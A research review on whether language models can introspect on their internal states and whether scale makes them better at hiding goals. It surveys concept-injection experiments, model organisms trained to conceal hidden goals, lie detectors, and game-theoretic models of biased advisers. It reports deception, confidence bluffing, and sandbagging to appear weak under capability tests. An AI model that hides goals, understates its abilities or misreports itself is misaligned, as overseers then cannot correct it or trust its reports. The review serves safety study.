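# Introspection and Strategic Misreporting as Language Models Scale

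## What a model's self-report is and why scale could help or harm it

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one fragment at a time, based on patterns in an enormous body of writing. Chat assistants such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini all run on one. People ask these assistants how sure they are of an answer, how they arrived at it, and whether they can tell that someone is testing them. The replies are self-reports. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) uses the term for statements a model makes about its own nature, inner workings or behaviour, and the term extends easily to statements about its abilities and goals.

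Self-reports interest safety researchers because they are easy to obtain. The other way to learn what goes on inside a model is interpretability, the study of its activations (the numbers a network computes between prompt and answer), which requires specialists, tools and access to the network. Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, told VentureBeat that asking a model how it reached an answer is appealing "because it's something anyone can do", but he also said that for now people should not trust what models tell them about their reasoning.

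A more capable model might describe itself more accurately, but it might also be better at giving a false description when doing so serves some aim.

### One question, followed through

Take a tester who types: "Do you have a goal you have not told us about?"

A model may have no hidden goal to report. But developers train it on examples and rewards instead of writing its goals down line by line, so it can end up with a goal that nobody intended. Researchers have also instilled such goals on purpose. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic trained a variant of Claude to pursue a hidden goal, and that the variant was reluctant to reveal it under direct questioning. Safety researchers call a model like this a model organism, after the laboratory mouse. Its makers know the hidden trait, so they can test their methods against it.

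If the model has the goal, it may or may not be able to tell. Here, "tell" means that information about the goal reaches the part of the computation that produces the answer. A network could steer its outputs towards some end without this happening, much as a person can have a habit without noticing it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that only a small set of a model's internal representations is available for report, alongside a much larger volume of automatic processing. If a goal figured only in the automatic processing, even a fully honest answer would omit it. The access rate, *a*, is the probability that a model with some property can tell that it has that property. It does not matter for *a* how the model can tell. A model might detect its goal from its own activations, or it might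 infer the goal from its earlier outputs, as any other reader could.

A model that knows the truth about itself may still report it falsely. The misreporting rate, *m*, is the probability that it does so when it has a motive to hide the truth. A tester can check the report against the model's behaviour elsewhere or examine its activations. The detection rate, *d*, is the probability that such an outside check catches a false report. For the Claude variant, direct questions revealed little, but interpretability methods found internal features that represented the behaviour.

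If a tester asks a model whether it has a hidden goal and it answers "No", the answer alone doesn't show whether the model is right, mistaken, or lying. The model may have no hidden goal. It may have one but be unable to detect it, or it may know about the goal and deny it.

### How a self-report goes wrong

A self-report fails from lack of access when the model has the property it is asked about, but no information about that property reaches its answer. The model then gives its default answer, which for questions about hidden goals is a polite denial.

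In confabulation, a model gives a plausible self-description that does not depend on the state it describes, without intending to deceive. Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 for a short poem about elephants and an account of the creative process behind it. Gemini produced six lines of verse and a six-step account that ran from brainstorming to revision. The revision step included the claim that Gemini had read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. Comșa and Shanahan attributed the whole account to mimicry, since a human poet might have written the same thing and the training data contain a lot of writing by human poets. The other five steps had no better basis, but they would have been much more convincing if the claim about reading aloud had not made the mimicry obvious.

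A report can even be true and still have no connection with the state it describes. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that describes itself as a transformer (the standard network design for language models) because it was trained to say so. The description is correct, but the model did not produce it by inspecting its own network.

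Strategic misreporting is making a statement about oneself that one represents as false, in order to serve an aim. It requires access to one's own states, so a model that cannot tell it has a goal cannot lie about having it. Transformer's *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'* illustrates this with an employee who calls in sick because they would like to go to the beach, and who must keep both the truth and the cover story in mind. Lindsey told the same outlet that he worries about the opposite problem in present models, which often seem unaware of their own deceptive behaviour.

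A false report is strategic only if it serves an aim, and a model can carry the truth internally yet deny it for no strategic reason. *Latent Introspection* (Kulveit, 2026) used concept injection, a technique in which researchers add a known concept's activation pattern to a model's activations and ask whether the model notices. A Qwen 32B model denied the injections in its answers while its inner layers carried clear signals of them. Lindsey suggests that in some such cases a trained tendency to refuse may mask the introspection. *LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026) looks at denials that come from the model's identity as an AI, which is supposed to have no mental states. A tester who found the truth in the activations and a denial in the output could easily call any of this lying, though that would be a stretch. An experiment on strategic misreporting therefore has to supply a motive and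 show that the false answers appear when the motive is present and disappear when it is removed.

How often a model misreports, measured by the misreporting rate *m*, is also separate from how skilfully it does so. A model that lies at every opportunity may be caught every time because its account contradicts its behaviour or its activations, while a model that rarely lies may go undetected. Greater skill would show up, if anywhere, as a lower detection rate *d*, but *d* depends just as much on the tools of whoever is checking. For example, Anthropic's variant with the hidden goal concealed that goal fairly well under questioning but not from people who could look inside the model.

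### What counts as introspection

Philosophers have long argued about what introspection is in humans, and Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) notes that it is still tricky to define. The debate about language models has moved faster and has focused on what should not count as introspection.

Under Comșa and Shanahan's deliberately light definition, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state through a causal process that links the state to the report. Their example of a report that qualifies is one about sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. The model cannot read the setting directly, but a high temperature makes its prose erratic, so it can estimate the temperature from its own text. The setting therefore affects the report through the text, and Comșa and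 Shanahan accept this as a minimal case of introspection.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) proposes that introspection must yield information about internal states more reliably than any process available to a third party that uses as much computation or less. This advantage is usually called privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates it with hunger, which a person feels and a companion has to infer. Song and colleagues give an example where it is missing. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, wakes them, shows them the reading and asks whether they have a fever. The person answers correctly, and a causal chain runs from the fever to the answer, but this doesn't count as introspection because anyone in the room could have read the thermometer.

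Song and colleagues then tried the temperature case on four GPT and Gemini models. They asked for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a computer game), at temperatures from 0 to 2, and had each model judge whether its own temperature was high or low. Every model nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one. In a second experiment, models judged their own temperature no better than other models did from the same text. No model beat chance in that comparison, so the result is stronger evidence about temperature as a test case than about privileged access in general. Song and colleagues point to *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), which fine-tuned models to predict their own responses and found that each did so better than a second model trained on the same facts about it.

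Like Song and colleagues, Lindsey rejects the light definition of introspection. He prefers to call what Binder and colleagues measured "self-modeling", because a fact such as "given this scenario, I would answer that way" is not a current internal state. He sets four criteria for introspective awareness.

Accuracy requires that the description be true. Grounding requires that the description depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. The phrase "transformer-based language model" fails this requirement. Internality requires that the state influence the description inside the network and not through the model's own output. A model that infers it is preoccupied with bread from having mentioned bread four times fails this requirement, as does the temperature guess.

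The fourth criterion, metacognitive representation, is the hardest to define precisely. Suppose an experimenter asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that push it to output the word "love". The model begins "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes it finish with "love". The answer is accurate, grounded and arguably internal, but the network never represented the fact that it had a thought about love before it produced the word. Lindsey requires such a representation, but concedes that his experiments give only indirect evidence of it.

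In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not sufficient, because everything a network does is a computation over its hidden states. A model that classifies the mood of a film review reads its own activations to do it, but nobody calls that introspection. They also imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity passes a threshold. Such a rule could be very reliable without monitoring anything. They want to see a second-order representation, one that is about the first-order state, and accuracy alone cannot establish that.

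Privileged access matters most to a tester asking about hidden goals. If another model could work out the answer equally well from the transcripts, the tester could ask that model and avoid the problem of trust. The metacognitive criterion is less obviously useful, but it bears on concealment. To hide a goal strategically, a model needs a second-order representation of the goal as something true of itself that the tester should not learn. A threshold rule has no such representation. Evidence that models meet this criterion, Lindsey's fourth, would therefore be encouraging about introspection, but it would also be evidence for one of the preconditions of lying.

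### The double forecast

In Lindsey's experiments, the two most capable models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, did best, though they noticed and named an injected concept on only about 20% of trials. He infers that introspective capabilities may emerge alongside other improvements in language models. If they do, models could report their uncertainty accurately, point out flaws in their reasoning and explain the motives behind their actions.

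In the same passage, Lindsey warns that a model with real introspective awareness might better recognise where its objectives differ from those its creators intended, and could learn to hide the difference by selectively reporting, misrepresenting or obfuscating its internal states. In that case, Lindsey writes, the main job of interpretability may shift from dissecting mechanisms to building "lie detectors" that validate models' self-reports.

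The hopeful half of the forecast has more support than the warning, because it extrapolates from a measurement. The warning is an argument about what introspection would make possible, since none of the experiments gave a model a reason to misreport. The nearest thing to evidence for it is a test in which models held an unrelated word in their activations while copying out a sentence.

Binder and colleagues wrote in 2024 that models able to introspect might use their knowledge of their own situation to get around human oversight. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, said of Lindsey's results that good introspection could be "super useful", but that it could also make models "more likely to decide to be unsafe, and better at being unsafe". Axios wrote in *Anthropic says its Claude models show signs of introspection* that the models might become safer, or just better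 at pretending to be safe. Lindsey expects the benefits to outweigh the risks, and Transformer adds the condition that somebody must be able to verify what the models report.

Sources disagree on whether introspection improves with capability. VentureBeat described Lindsey's results as showing a clear trend. Lindsey told Transformer that "there's not a clear trend line", and his data support this, because performance did not track capability closely below the top two models. After a further year of experiments by many groups, Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and thinks other factors account for much of the apparent introspection. In *Introspective Interpretability*, Li says it is an open problem whether introspection emerges from ordinary training at larger scale, and guesses that some forms will not, such as identifying which of a model's own circuits performed a computation.

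### What "scale" measures

Part of the mess comes from the word "scale", which covers several different yardsticks.

The oldest measure of scale is the number of parameters, the network's adjustable weights. Singh and colleagues, for instance, tested versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Training compute is the total arithmetic done during training. It usually rises with size, but a small model trained for a long time can use more compute than a large one trained briefly. A capability index combines scores on many standard tests into a single number, so it measures what a model can do, not the resources used to build it. The choice of tests can bias the index.

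Researchers can also use release order as a stand-in for scale when a company publishes neither size nor compute. Lindsey lists his nine Claude models by release date and notes that this order largely reflects capability. The main exception is Opus 3, which outperforms some later models in some areas. A comparison by release date reflects everything the developer changed between models, not only scale.

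Post-training is the change that causes the most trouble. Developers first train a network to predict text (pretraining), then train it to behave as an assistant, which includes following instructions, refusing certain requests, and talking about itself in a certain way. Post-training can give two models very different habits of self-description, regardless of their size.

Lindsey compared public Claude models with unreleased "helpful-only" variants, which share the public versions' pretrained networks but went through different post-training, designed to avoid refusals. A gap between a public model and its variant therefore cannot come from network size or pretraining. Some older public models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and their variants did better. Other variants claimed to detect injected thoughts when nobody had injected any, an error the public models did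 not make once in 100 trials. Networks fresh from pretraining showed no net ability to detect injections. Post-training thus seems to affect both whether an ability shows and how readily a model claims to have it. Lindsey says he cannot tell whether the differences among the finished models come from pretraining, post-training or both.

This problem affects misreporting at least as much, because developers also reward honest answers during post-training. If a newer and larger model lies less often, the cause may be its size or more honesty training. The cleanest comparison would give the same post-training to models of several sizes from one family, but outsiders can do this only with models whose weights are public. For introspection, Lindsey suggests an easier remedy, which is to train every model briefly on introspective tasks before the test to reduce the influence of habits left over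 from post-training.

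## How better self-knowledge and better concealment combine

Even if these measurement problems were solved and the tester knew the access rate *a*, the misreporting rate *m* and the detection rate *d* for the question about a hidden goal, they would still have to work out how much evidence a "No" provides. The toy calculation below uses invented numbers and is not based on a published model, but it shows how the three rates interact.

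### What a denial is worth

Let *p* be the tester's probability, before asking anything, that the model has a hidden goal. If the model does have one, a warning can reach the tester by two routes. The model may recognise the goal and admit it, which has probability *a*(1 − *m*). Or it may recognise the goal and deny it, and an outside check may catch the lie, which has probability *amd*. The sum is the warning rate:

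*s* = *a*[(1 − *m*) + *md*]

Models without a hidden goal can set off warnings too, by confessing to a goal they don't have or by failing a lie detector while telling the truth. Call the probability of this *f*, the false-alarm rate. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a hidden goal after a denial that raised no suspicion:

*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

The table uses *p* = 0.1, so one model in ten has a hidden goal.

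| Model | *a* | *m* | *d* | *s* | Hidden goal after a denial, *f* = 0 | Hidden goal after a denial, *f* = 0.05 | Hidden goal after a warning, *f* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor access, honest | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 7.2% | 7.6% | 40% |
| Good access, honest | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.1% | 1.2% | 67% |
| Good access, usually lies, no checks | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.09 | 9.2% | 9.6% | 17% |
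| Good access, usually lies, checks catch half | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.495 | 5.3% | 5.6% | 52% |

The tester starts with a probability of 10%. With no false alarms, a denial from an honest model with poor access lowers it to 7.2%, and a denial from an honest model with three times the access lowers it to 1.1%. But if the model with better access lies nine times out of ten, its denial lowers the probability only to 9.2%, a smaller drop than the honest model with poor access produces. Catching half of the lies recovers a good part of the loss.

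False alarms make a warning much weaker evidence here but hardly change the value of a denial. With *f* = 0, every warning proves that the model has a hidden goal. With *f* = 0.05, a warning about the model that usually lies leaves only a 17% chance of a hidden goal, because true warnings are rare and there are nine innocent models for every guilty one. If *f* rose to 0.09, the rate at which that model warns when it does have a hidden goal, its answer would carry no information about whether it has one. If *f* were any higher, a denial would make a hidden goal more likely.

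Some models do confess falsely, as Lindsey's helpful-only Claude variants did. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found unreliable introspection in Llama 3.3 70B, the model researchers most often use as a base for model organisms. The tester also controls part of *f*, since lowering a lie detector's threshold makes it catch more lies and accuse more honest models.

### When better access is enough

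Without outside checks, *d* is zero and the warning rate is *a*(1 − *m*). It rises only if *a* grows by a larger factor than 1 − *m* shrinks by. In the table, access triples from 0.3 to 0.9, so if the model starts out fully honest, the warning rate rises as long as *m* stays below two-thirds.

With checks, the formula for the warning rate rearranges to *s* = *a*[1 − *m*(1 − *d*)], where *m*(1 − *d*) is the rate of uncaught lies. A given reduction in that rate raises *s* by the same amount whether models lie less or testers catch more. Detection also keeps *s* from falling below *ad*. If checks catch half of all lies, a model with *a* = 0.9 that always lies still triggers a warning 45% of the time, more often than the honest model with poor access.

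There is a simple argument that misreporting must eventually outweigh gains in access. Access cannot exceed 1, so a model that already recognises half of its hidden goals can at most double its access, while the honest share, 1 − *m*, can keep halving. Suppose each generation of models halves the share of its goals that it fails to recognise, but its honest share also falls by a fifth. Starting from *a* = 0.3 and *m* = 0, with no outside checks, the warning rate over seven generations is 0.30, 0.52, 0.53, 0.47, 0.39, 0.32, 0.26. Research on self-reports would look successful at first, but a forecast extrapolated from the first two generations would be badly wrong by the seventh.

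The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on the premise that models have a motive to hide their goals, and that this motive keeps strengthening with capability until they are almost never honest. If *m* instead levels off at 0.4, the warning rate rises towards 0.6 and stays there.

Training might keep *m* low. It might also leave fewer models with a motive to conceal their goals, which is a separate benefit because *m* applies only to models with such a motive. If only a share *q* of the models with a hidden goal have a reason to conceal it, *qm* should replace *m* in the formula. A model with an unintended preference for long answers, for example, may have no reason to deny it.

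Whether training can reliably do this is an empirical question. *Evolving Deception* (2026) found that guidance towards honesty worked well on a Qwen model, but a Kimi model still chose deception 30% of the time. The agents used deception to beat an opponent and had no hidden goals to protect, so the result is evidence about how persistent a motive can be, but only loosely relevant to self-reports.

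The argument would also fail if *d* rose. As *a* and *m* both approach 1, the warning rate approaches *d*, so even in the worst case a self-report is still as useful as the lie detector used to check it. Cooney and colleagues found that detectors did better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie, but much worse when the lie came from training, which is closer to the case considered here.

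### Access makes both confession and lying possible

The toy calculation treats *a* and *m* as separate dials, but confession and strategic lying both depend on access, so better access enables both.

When access rises from 0.3 to 0.9 in the model that lies nine times out of ten, confessions rise from 3% of cases to 9%, lies rise from 27% to 81%, and honest ignorance falls from 70% to 10%. The tester gets three times as many confessions, so better access does not hurt the tester if *m* and *d* stay constant. But most denials were honest mistakes before the increase, and nearly nine in ten are lies after it.

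This change in the mix affects which tools work. A lie detector doesn't help with a model that sincerely believes it has no hidden goal, because even a perfect detector would classify the denial as honest. The detector adds *amd* to the warning rate, and this term grows with access.

Cooney and colleagues think it is likely possible to train a model that has misaligned goals but isn't aware enough of them to report them, even if it were honest. Developers therefore need to audit directly for bad goals, however well lie detection works. But Cooney and colleagues also argue that the most dangerous forms of misalignment may require awareness, because a model has to keep track of what it is trying to do if it is to pursue a sophisticated plan over many separate conversations without getting caught.

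If both observations are right, a single average value of *a* combines two different kinds of goal. Some goals work like habits, and for these *m* is irrelevant and better access can only help. Goals that require planning start with *a* close to 1, so better introspection adds little and the outcome depends on *m* and *d*. Progress in introspection would then help most with the habit-like goals, which are less dangerous.

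Researchers encounter the same link between self-knowledge and concealment when they try to train models to lie. A model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they supposedly conceal. So they trained 13 new ones that state the hidden belief in their chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before its answer. One of these believed that its user was female. It used feminine endings when translating the user's sentence into French, but denied having any information about the user's gender when asked.

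A study of vision-language models, which take images as well as text, suggests that the form in which a model holds information also affects how well it can misreport it. In *Read, Then Shade?*, Hasani Balyani (2026) showed models a red circle above a numbered axis and asked them to report its position to a client. The prompt promised a simulated payment for a report three units to one side of the true position. When the prompt gave the position in words, the small model Qwen2.5-VL 3B reported the exact false position that earned the payment in all 120 scenes. When the model had to read the position from the image, it did so in only 87, although it read all 120 correctly when simply asked where the circle was. Adding the position in words to the image prompt brought the count back to 120, and the gap nearly vanished when the model wrote down its reading before giving its report.

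That experiment concerns facts about a picture, not introspection, and covers only four small models, one of which showed no reliable gap. Still, it distinguishes having information from having it in a form usable for a precise lie. Similarly, a model with a faint sense of its own goal might conceal it clumsily, and clearer access to the goal would then improve both its lies and its confessions about it. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) adds that introspection could help models sandbag, or deliberately underperform to hide an ability.

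### What a biased adviser can credibly say

Economists have studied informed but self-interested advisers for decades, and in their models the rate of lying depends on the situation. This work starts with *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), which is about cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing to send and that nobody can verify.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) works through the standard example, in which a sender sees a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and sends a message to a receiver, who then picks an action. The receiver wants the action to equal the number, while the sender wants it to be higher by a fixed, known bias *b*. Complete honesty cannot last, because if the receiver believed every message, the sender would add *b* to each one. The two can instead settle into an arrangement where the sender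 reveals only which interval the number lies in and the receiver picks the midpoint.

A sender whose number falls exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages, so each interval is longer than the one below it by 4*b*. With *b* = 0.12 there are at most two intervals, from 0 to 0.26 and from 0.26 to 1, and the receiver responds with 0.13 or 0.63. A sender who sees 0.26 would like an action of 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both responses. With *b* = 0.01 there can be seven intervals. When *b* is 0.25 or more, there is only one interval, so the message conveys no information.

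Sobel and Crawford proved that equilibrium communication takes this interval form under fairly general conditions. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrected errors in the proof, and the theorem stands. The question about hidden goals is a harder case than the example. If every model wants the tester to clear it, whether or not it has a hidden goal, the model and the tester have no common interest, and a denial that carries no penalty gives the tester no information. This case corresponds to *m* = 1 and *d* = 0 in the toy calculation.

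A sender who knows more does not always leave the receiver better informed. In *Imperfect Information and Credible Communication*, Fischer and Stocken (2001) showed that when the two have conflicting incentives, the receiver gets the most information when the sender's own information is imperfect.

The numerical example shows how this can happen. If *b* stays at 0.12 but the sender learns only which quarter of the range the number lies in, the best guesses for neighbouring quarters are 0.25 apart. Telling the truth leaves the action 0.12 below what the sender wants, and claiming the next quarter up would leave it 0.13 above, so the sender tells the truth and the receiver learns the quarter. The receiver's average squared error is then about 0.005, compared with 0.035 when the sender knows the exact number but can credibly convey only two lopsided intervals. With finer knowledge, the sender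 can gain from small lies, and the receiver, who expects them, stops believing fine-grained claims. Better access never hurts by itself in the toy calculation, but it does here, even though the sender's bias has not changed.

*Bayesian Bullshit* (2024) considers a sender who may have no information, and finds that this possibility changes what informed senders say. If the uninformed sender also wants a higher action, the receiver does worse than with a sender who certainly knows the truth. Models that confabulate reassuring denials could have a similar effect, by making it harder to detect false denials from models that know the truth. Theory therefore does not settle whether raising *a* makes reports more informative when the motive to mislead stays the same.

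Real language models reveal more than this theory predicts a sender will. Hasani Balyani and colleagues put eight of them in the sender's position, telling each one the number, its bias and its payoff, and logged 39,569 calls. The models announced the number plus their bias rather than something vague, so 0.40 became 0.52, and any receiver who knew the bias could subtract it. On a scale where 1 is full revelation, their messages scored between 0.82 and 0.96 across the positive biases, compared with 0.18 to 0.53 for the most informative equilibrium. The models' range excludes Llama 3.3 70B, which often ignored the required format.

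The four reasoning models in the study could produce the equilibrium when they had help. Once the prompt gave the number of intervals, they stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of messages, depending on the model and the bias, whereas the other four models almost never did. Without the hint, none of them used the equilibrium. Vagueness would not have helped them, so this result does not show good character. The receiver was a statistical procedure that had learned to decode each sender's messages, and against such a receiver a vague sender does worse than a transparent one. Hasani Balyani and colleagues say that their experiment leaves open what the models would do when vagueness helps the sender.

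A deeper mismatch is that cheap-talk theory assumes a sender with settled beliefs and a settled aim. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a language model's beliefs change easily with context, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A model told about its payoff in a prompt may be playing a biased adviser, so results from payoff experiments are hard to apply to a model with a goal of its own.

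### When lying has a price

In cheap talk models, senders can lie without penalty. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, adds a penalty that grows with the size of the lie. When the penalty is very high, senders come close to telling the truth. When it is very low, they exaggerate wildly and many send the same top messages, so the receiver can't tell them apart. In between, nearly everyone exaggerates and the receiver discounts their claims, so a sender who told the truth would look worse than they are.

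In Kartik's model, audits that punish false reports or an aversion to lying can discourage misreporting, and both have rough counterparts in language models. Honesty training could act like an aversion. Outside checks could act like audits, provided that the model expects them and the consequences influence its reports. In that case a higher *d* both catches lies and deters them, so treating *m* and *d* as independent understates the value of detection.

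The effect of a penalty also depends on what it punishes. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) separates a penalty for literal untruth from a penalty for creating false beliefs, in a setting where the available language describes the facts imperfectly. Raising the penalty for untruth reduces exaggeration, but it also pushes the sender to follow the imprecise language more literally, so the message becomes less informative. Raising the penalty for deception makes messages more informative and more exaggerated, though the receiver can predict the exaggeration and correct for it. Human vocabulary fits the internal states of a neural network badly, so training that punishes only literal falsehood could leave a model reciting approved phrases about itself that tell the tester very little.

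Better outside information can also backfire. In the model of *Cheap Talk with an Informed Receiver*, a receiver who already knows more can generally learn less from a biased sender, and one who knows as much as the sender learns nothing from talk even when the bias is tiny. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* finds that outside information leads senders to reveal more in some settings and less in others, and that it sometimes leaves the receiver worse off. A tester with good interpretability tools may therefore catch more lies, but the model may also tell them less that is worth checking.

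### Claims that a test can refute

A model can misdescribe itself by claiming too much or too little, and one of these errors is easier to catch than the other. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves this for claims about which inputs a model can tell apart. His theory puts two inputs in the same group if the model cannot tell them apart, so the model must give the same reply to every input in a group.

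Suppose a model falsely claims that it can tell a safety test from ordinary use. It will answer a test prompt and its ordinary counterpart identically because it can't tell them apart. If the two prompts require different answers, an examiner who can distinguish them will see the model fail on at least one. Now suppose a model can tell them apart but claims that it can't. It can ignore the difference and answer both prompts as a model without the ability would, and no behavioural test will contradict its claim.

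A model that denies a hidden goal resembles one that understates its abilities, although Mahran's proof covers only the ability to draw distinctions, not goals. If the resemblance holds, *d* is zero for a perfect concealer whenever the tester has only behaviour to go on. A positive *d* has to come from flaws in the concealment or from evidence the model doesn't control, such as a log it cannot write to. Testers can keep *f* low by testing claims of ability and rejecting the false ones.

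Mahran also shows that even an honest model cannot report one kind of blind spot from its own experience. If two inputs look the same to the model, it cannot discover that they differ by perceiving them one at a time.

The theorem's assumptions fit language models only in part. The theorem requires that a reply depend only on the current input, including any random seed, which rules out agents that carry memories from one test to the next. It also treats distinctions as all or nothing, while a network's distinctions are noisy and graded. A model that can copy its prompt word for word can already tell all prompts apart, so false claims about this ability should be rare in practice. The exaggerations that matter are about competence, and ordinary tests can expose them.

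The result about concealment also has a gap, because Mahran proves that a perfect imitation of a less able model exists, but not that any actual model could compute it or would choose to. A concealer must know how the weaker model would behave, including its mistakes, so real concealers will probably make errors. But an error shows only that the model differs from the one it is imitating. Before calling that difference concealment, the tester needs some independent idea of how a genuinely weak model behaves.

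### Reputation and the direction of the lie

Mahran's theorem doesn't establish which kind of lie a model has an incentive to tell. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies this question for an agent that earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it. The user can do the task herself, which is reliable but more expensive. Before each of two rounds, the agent privately learns whether its chance of success is high or low, then reports high or low confidence. Agents differ in ability, and some always report honestly while others report whatever maximises their fees. The user doesn't know which kind she has, and she has to delegate a task to find out whether the agent would succeed at it.

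Honest reporting is not an equilibrium in this game. If the user believed that all agents were honest, she would blame any failure on bad luck, and an agent could bluff without penalty. How far a strategic agent inflates its confidence depends on its reputation and its patience. It always claims high confidence if the user would still trust it after one failure. If one failure would end that trust, the agent bluffs every time only when it values today's fee over tomorrow's by enough to outweigh the chance of failing. Otherwise, it bluffs some of the time.

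Under-reporting requires more unusual conditions. An agent benefits from hiding a high chance of success only if the user treats a report of low confidence as at least as good a sign as a report of high confidence. Honest agents make this harder because they report high confidence when their chances are high. Strategic agents can reverse the meaning of the reports only if they outnumber honest ones, so the user must believe that fewer than half of all agents are honest. Even then, an agent that under-reports its good chances must also over-report some of its bad ones.

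Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's place and gave it its true chances of success, which amounts to setting *a* to 1. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail, and under-reported on fewer than 2% of the others. A user who believed these reports would lose 68% of the gain she could have had from delegating to an honest agent. Most of that loss would remain even if she knew exactly how the model misreports, because the reports no longer contain the information she needs.

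The model bluffed less than the theory predicts because it underestimated how often the user would act on a high report. Its stated estimate was about 68%, when she always would, and its choices nearly always followed from its stated expectations. By the same reasoning, a model with a more accurate picture of its user would bluff more. This is one way *m* could rise with capability while the motive stays the same.

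The near absence of under-reporting should not reassure a safety tester either. The agent in the Confidence Game is rewarded for looking capable, so it exaggerates, and the user discovers some of the exaggeration when delegated tasks fail. A model being tested for dangerous abilities may have the opposite incentive, since it could be released if it looks weak but restricted if it looks strong. It would then do best to understate its abilities, and according to Mahran's theorem, behavioural tests cannot detect that kind of lie.

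## Whether larger models detect their own internal states better

The calculations above take the access rate *a* as given. Measuring it is difficult because researchers can tell whether a self-report is correct only if they already know the model's internal state. Concept injection avoids this problem by putting a known state into the network and asking the model about it. Lindsey's late-2025 version is the one other researchers have copied and criticised.

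### How concept injection works

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For each fragment of text, it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Concept injection changes those numbers without changing the text.

To get a vector for the word "bread", Lindsey gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and records the residual stream at one layer just before the reply begins. He then subtracts the average of the same recording for many other words, which removes what all such prompts have in common:

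*v* = *h*(bread) − average *h*(other words)

In an unrelated conversation, he adds the vector back at the same layer, multiplied by a strength α:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

He tells the model that he can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials. Then he asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection starts just before this question and continues while the model answers.

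Results depend heavily on the layer and strength of the injection. If the injection is too weak, the model usually doesn't detect it. If it is too strong, the concept dominates the response. One model injected with "dust" reported a faint speck of dust, as though it were looking at one. At higher strengths, the output often turns into gibberish. Lindsey tries many combinations of layer and strength and reports the best. For Claude Opus 4.1, this was a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network, at a strength of 2.

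Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, grades the answers. An answer passes only if it is coherent, says that there is an injected thought, names the right concept, and reports the thought before using the word for it. The last condition enforces Lindsey's internality criterion. In one failed trial, the model denied any injection, wrote that its mental state felt like "my typical amphitheaters", remarked that this was odd, and then correctly reported a thought about amphitheaters, which it could have inferred from reading its own sentence.

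Lindsey also ran control trials with no injection to measure the false-alarm rate. Another control tested whether injection simply makes the model answer yes, by asking unrelated questions whose answer is "no" during an injection. Injection did not have this effect in Opus 4.1. Random vectors had to be much larger than concept vectors before the model detected them, and even then it detected them in only 9 of 100 trials.

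### What Lindsey found across Claude models

Opus 4.1 passed about 20% of trials at its best layer and strength, with no false alarms in 100 control trials. Among the other Claude models, apart from Opus 4, performance was not strongly linked to capability, so the evidence for a trend within Claude depends on these two closely related models.

Two further tests support this. In one, Lindsey injected a word into the model's activations while it read an unrelated sentence. He then asked the model either to name the word it was thinking about or to repeat the sentence exactly. Every model performed both tasks well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best.

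In the other test, he inserted a random word such as "bread" into the conversation as though the model had said it, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Models normally called it an accident. But if he had injected the vector for "bread" earlier in the conversation, Opus 4.1 was more likely to accept the word as its own, and it made up a reason for having said it. As a control, he injected a different concept. The two Opus models again showed the largest effect.

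The effect on inserted words peaked just over halfway through the network, not at the two-thirds point, so the two abilities probably depend on different mechanisms. A model could improve at one without improving at the other, which makes it risky to treat *a* as a single number. (Lindsey's test of deliberate control over internal states shows this too, since every model passed it regardless of capability.)

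Detection also depends on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the rate of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised the concept.

### Finding the altered sentence

Researchers outside Anthropic cannot inject anything into Claude's activations, so they use models with public weights. Their first problem was that an injection can make a small model answer yes to any question.

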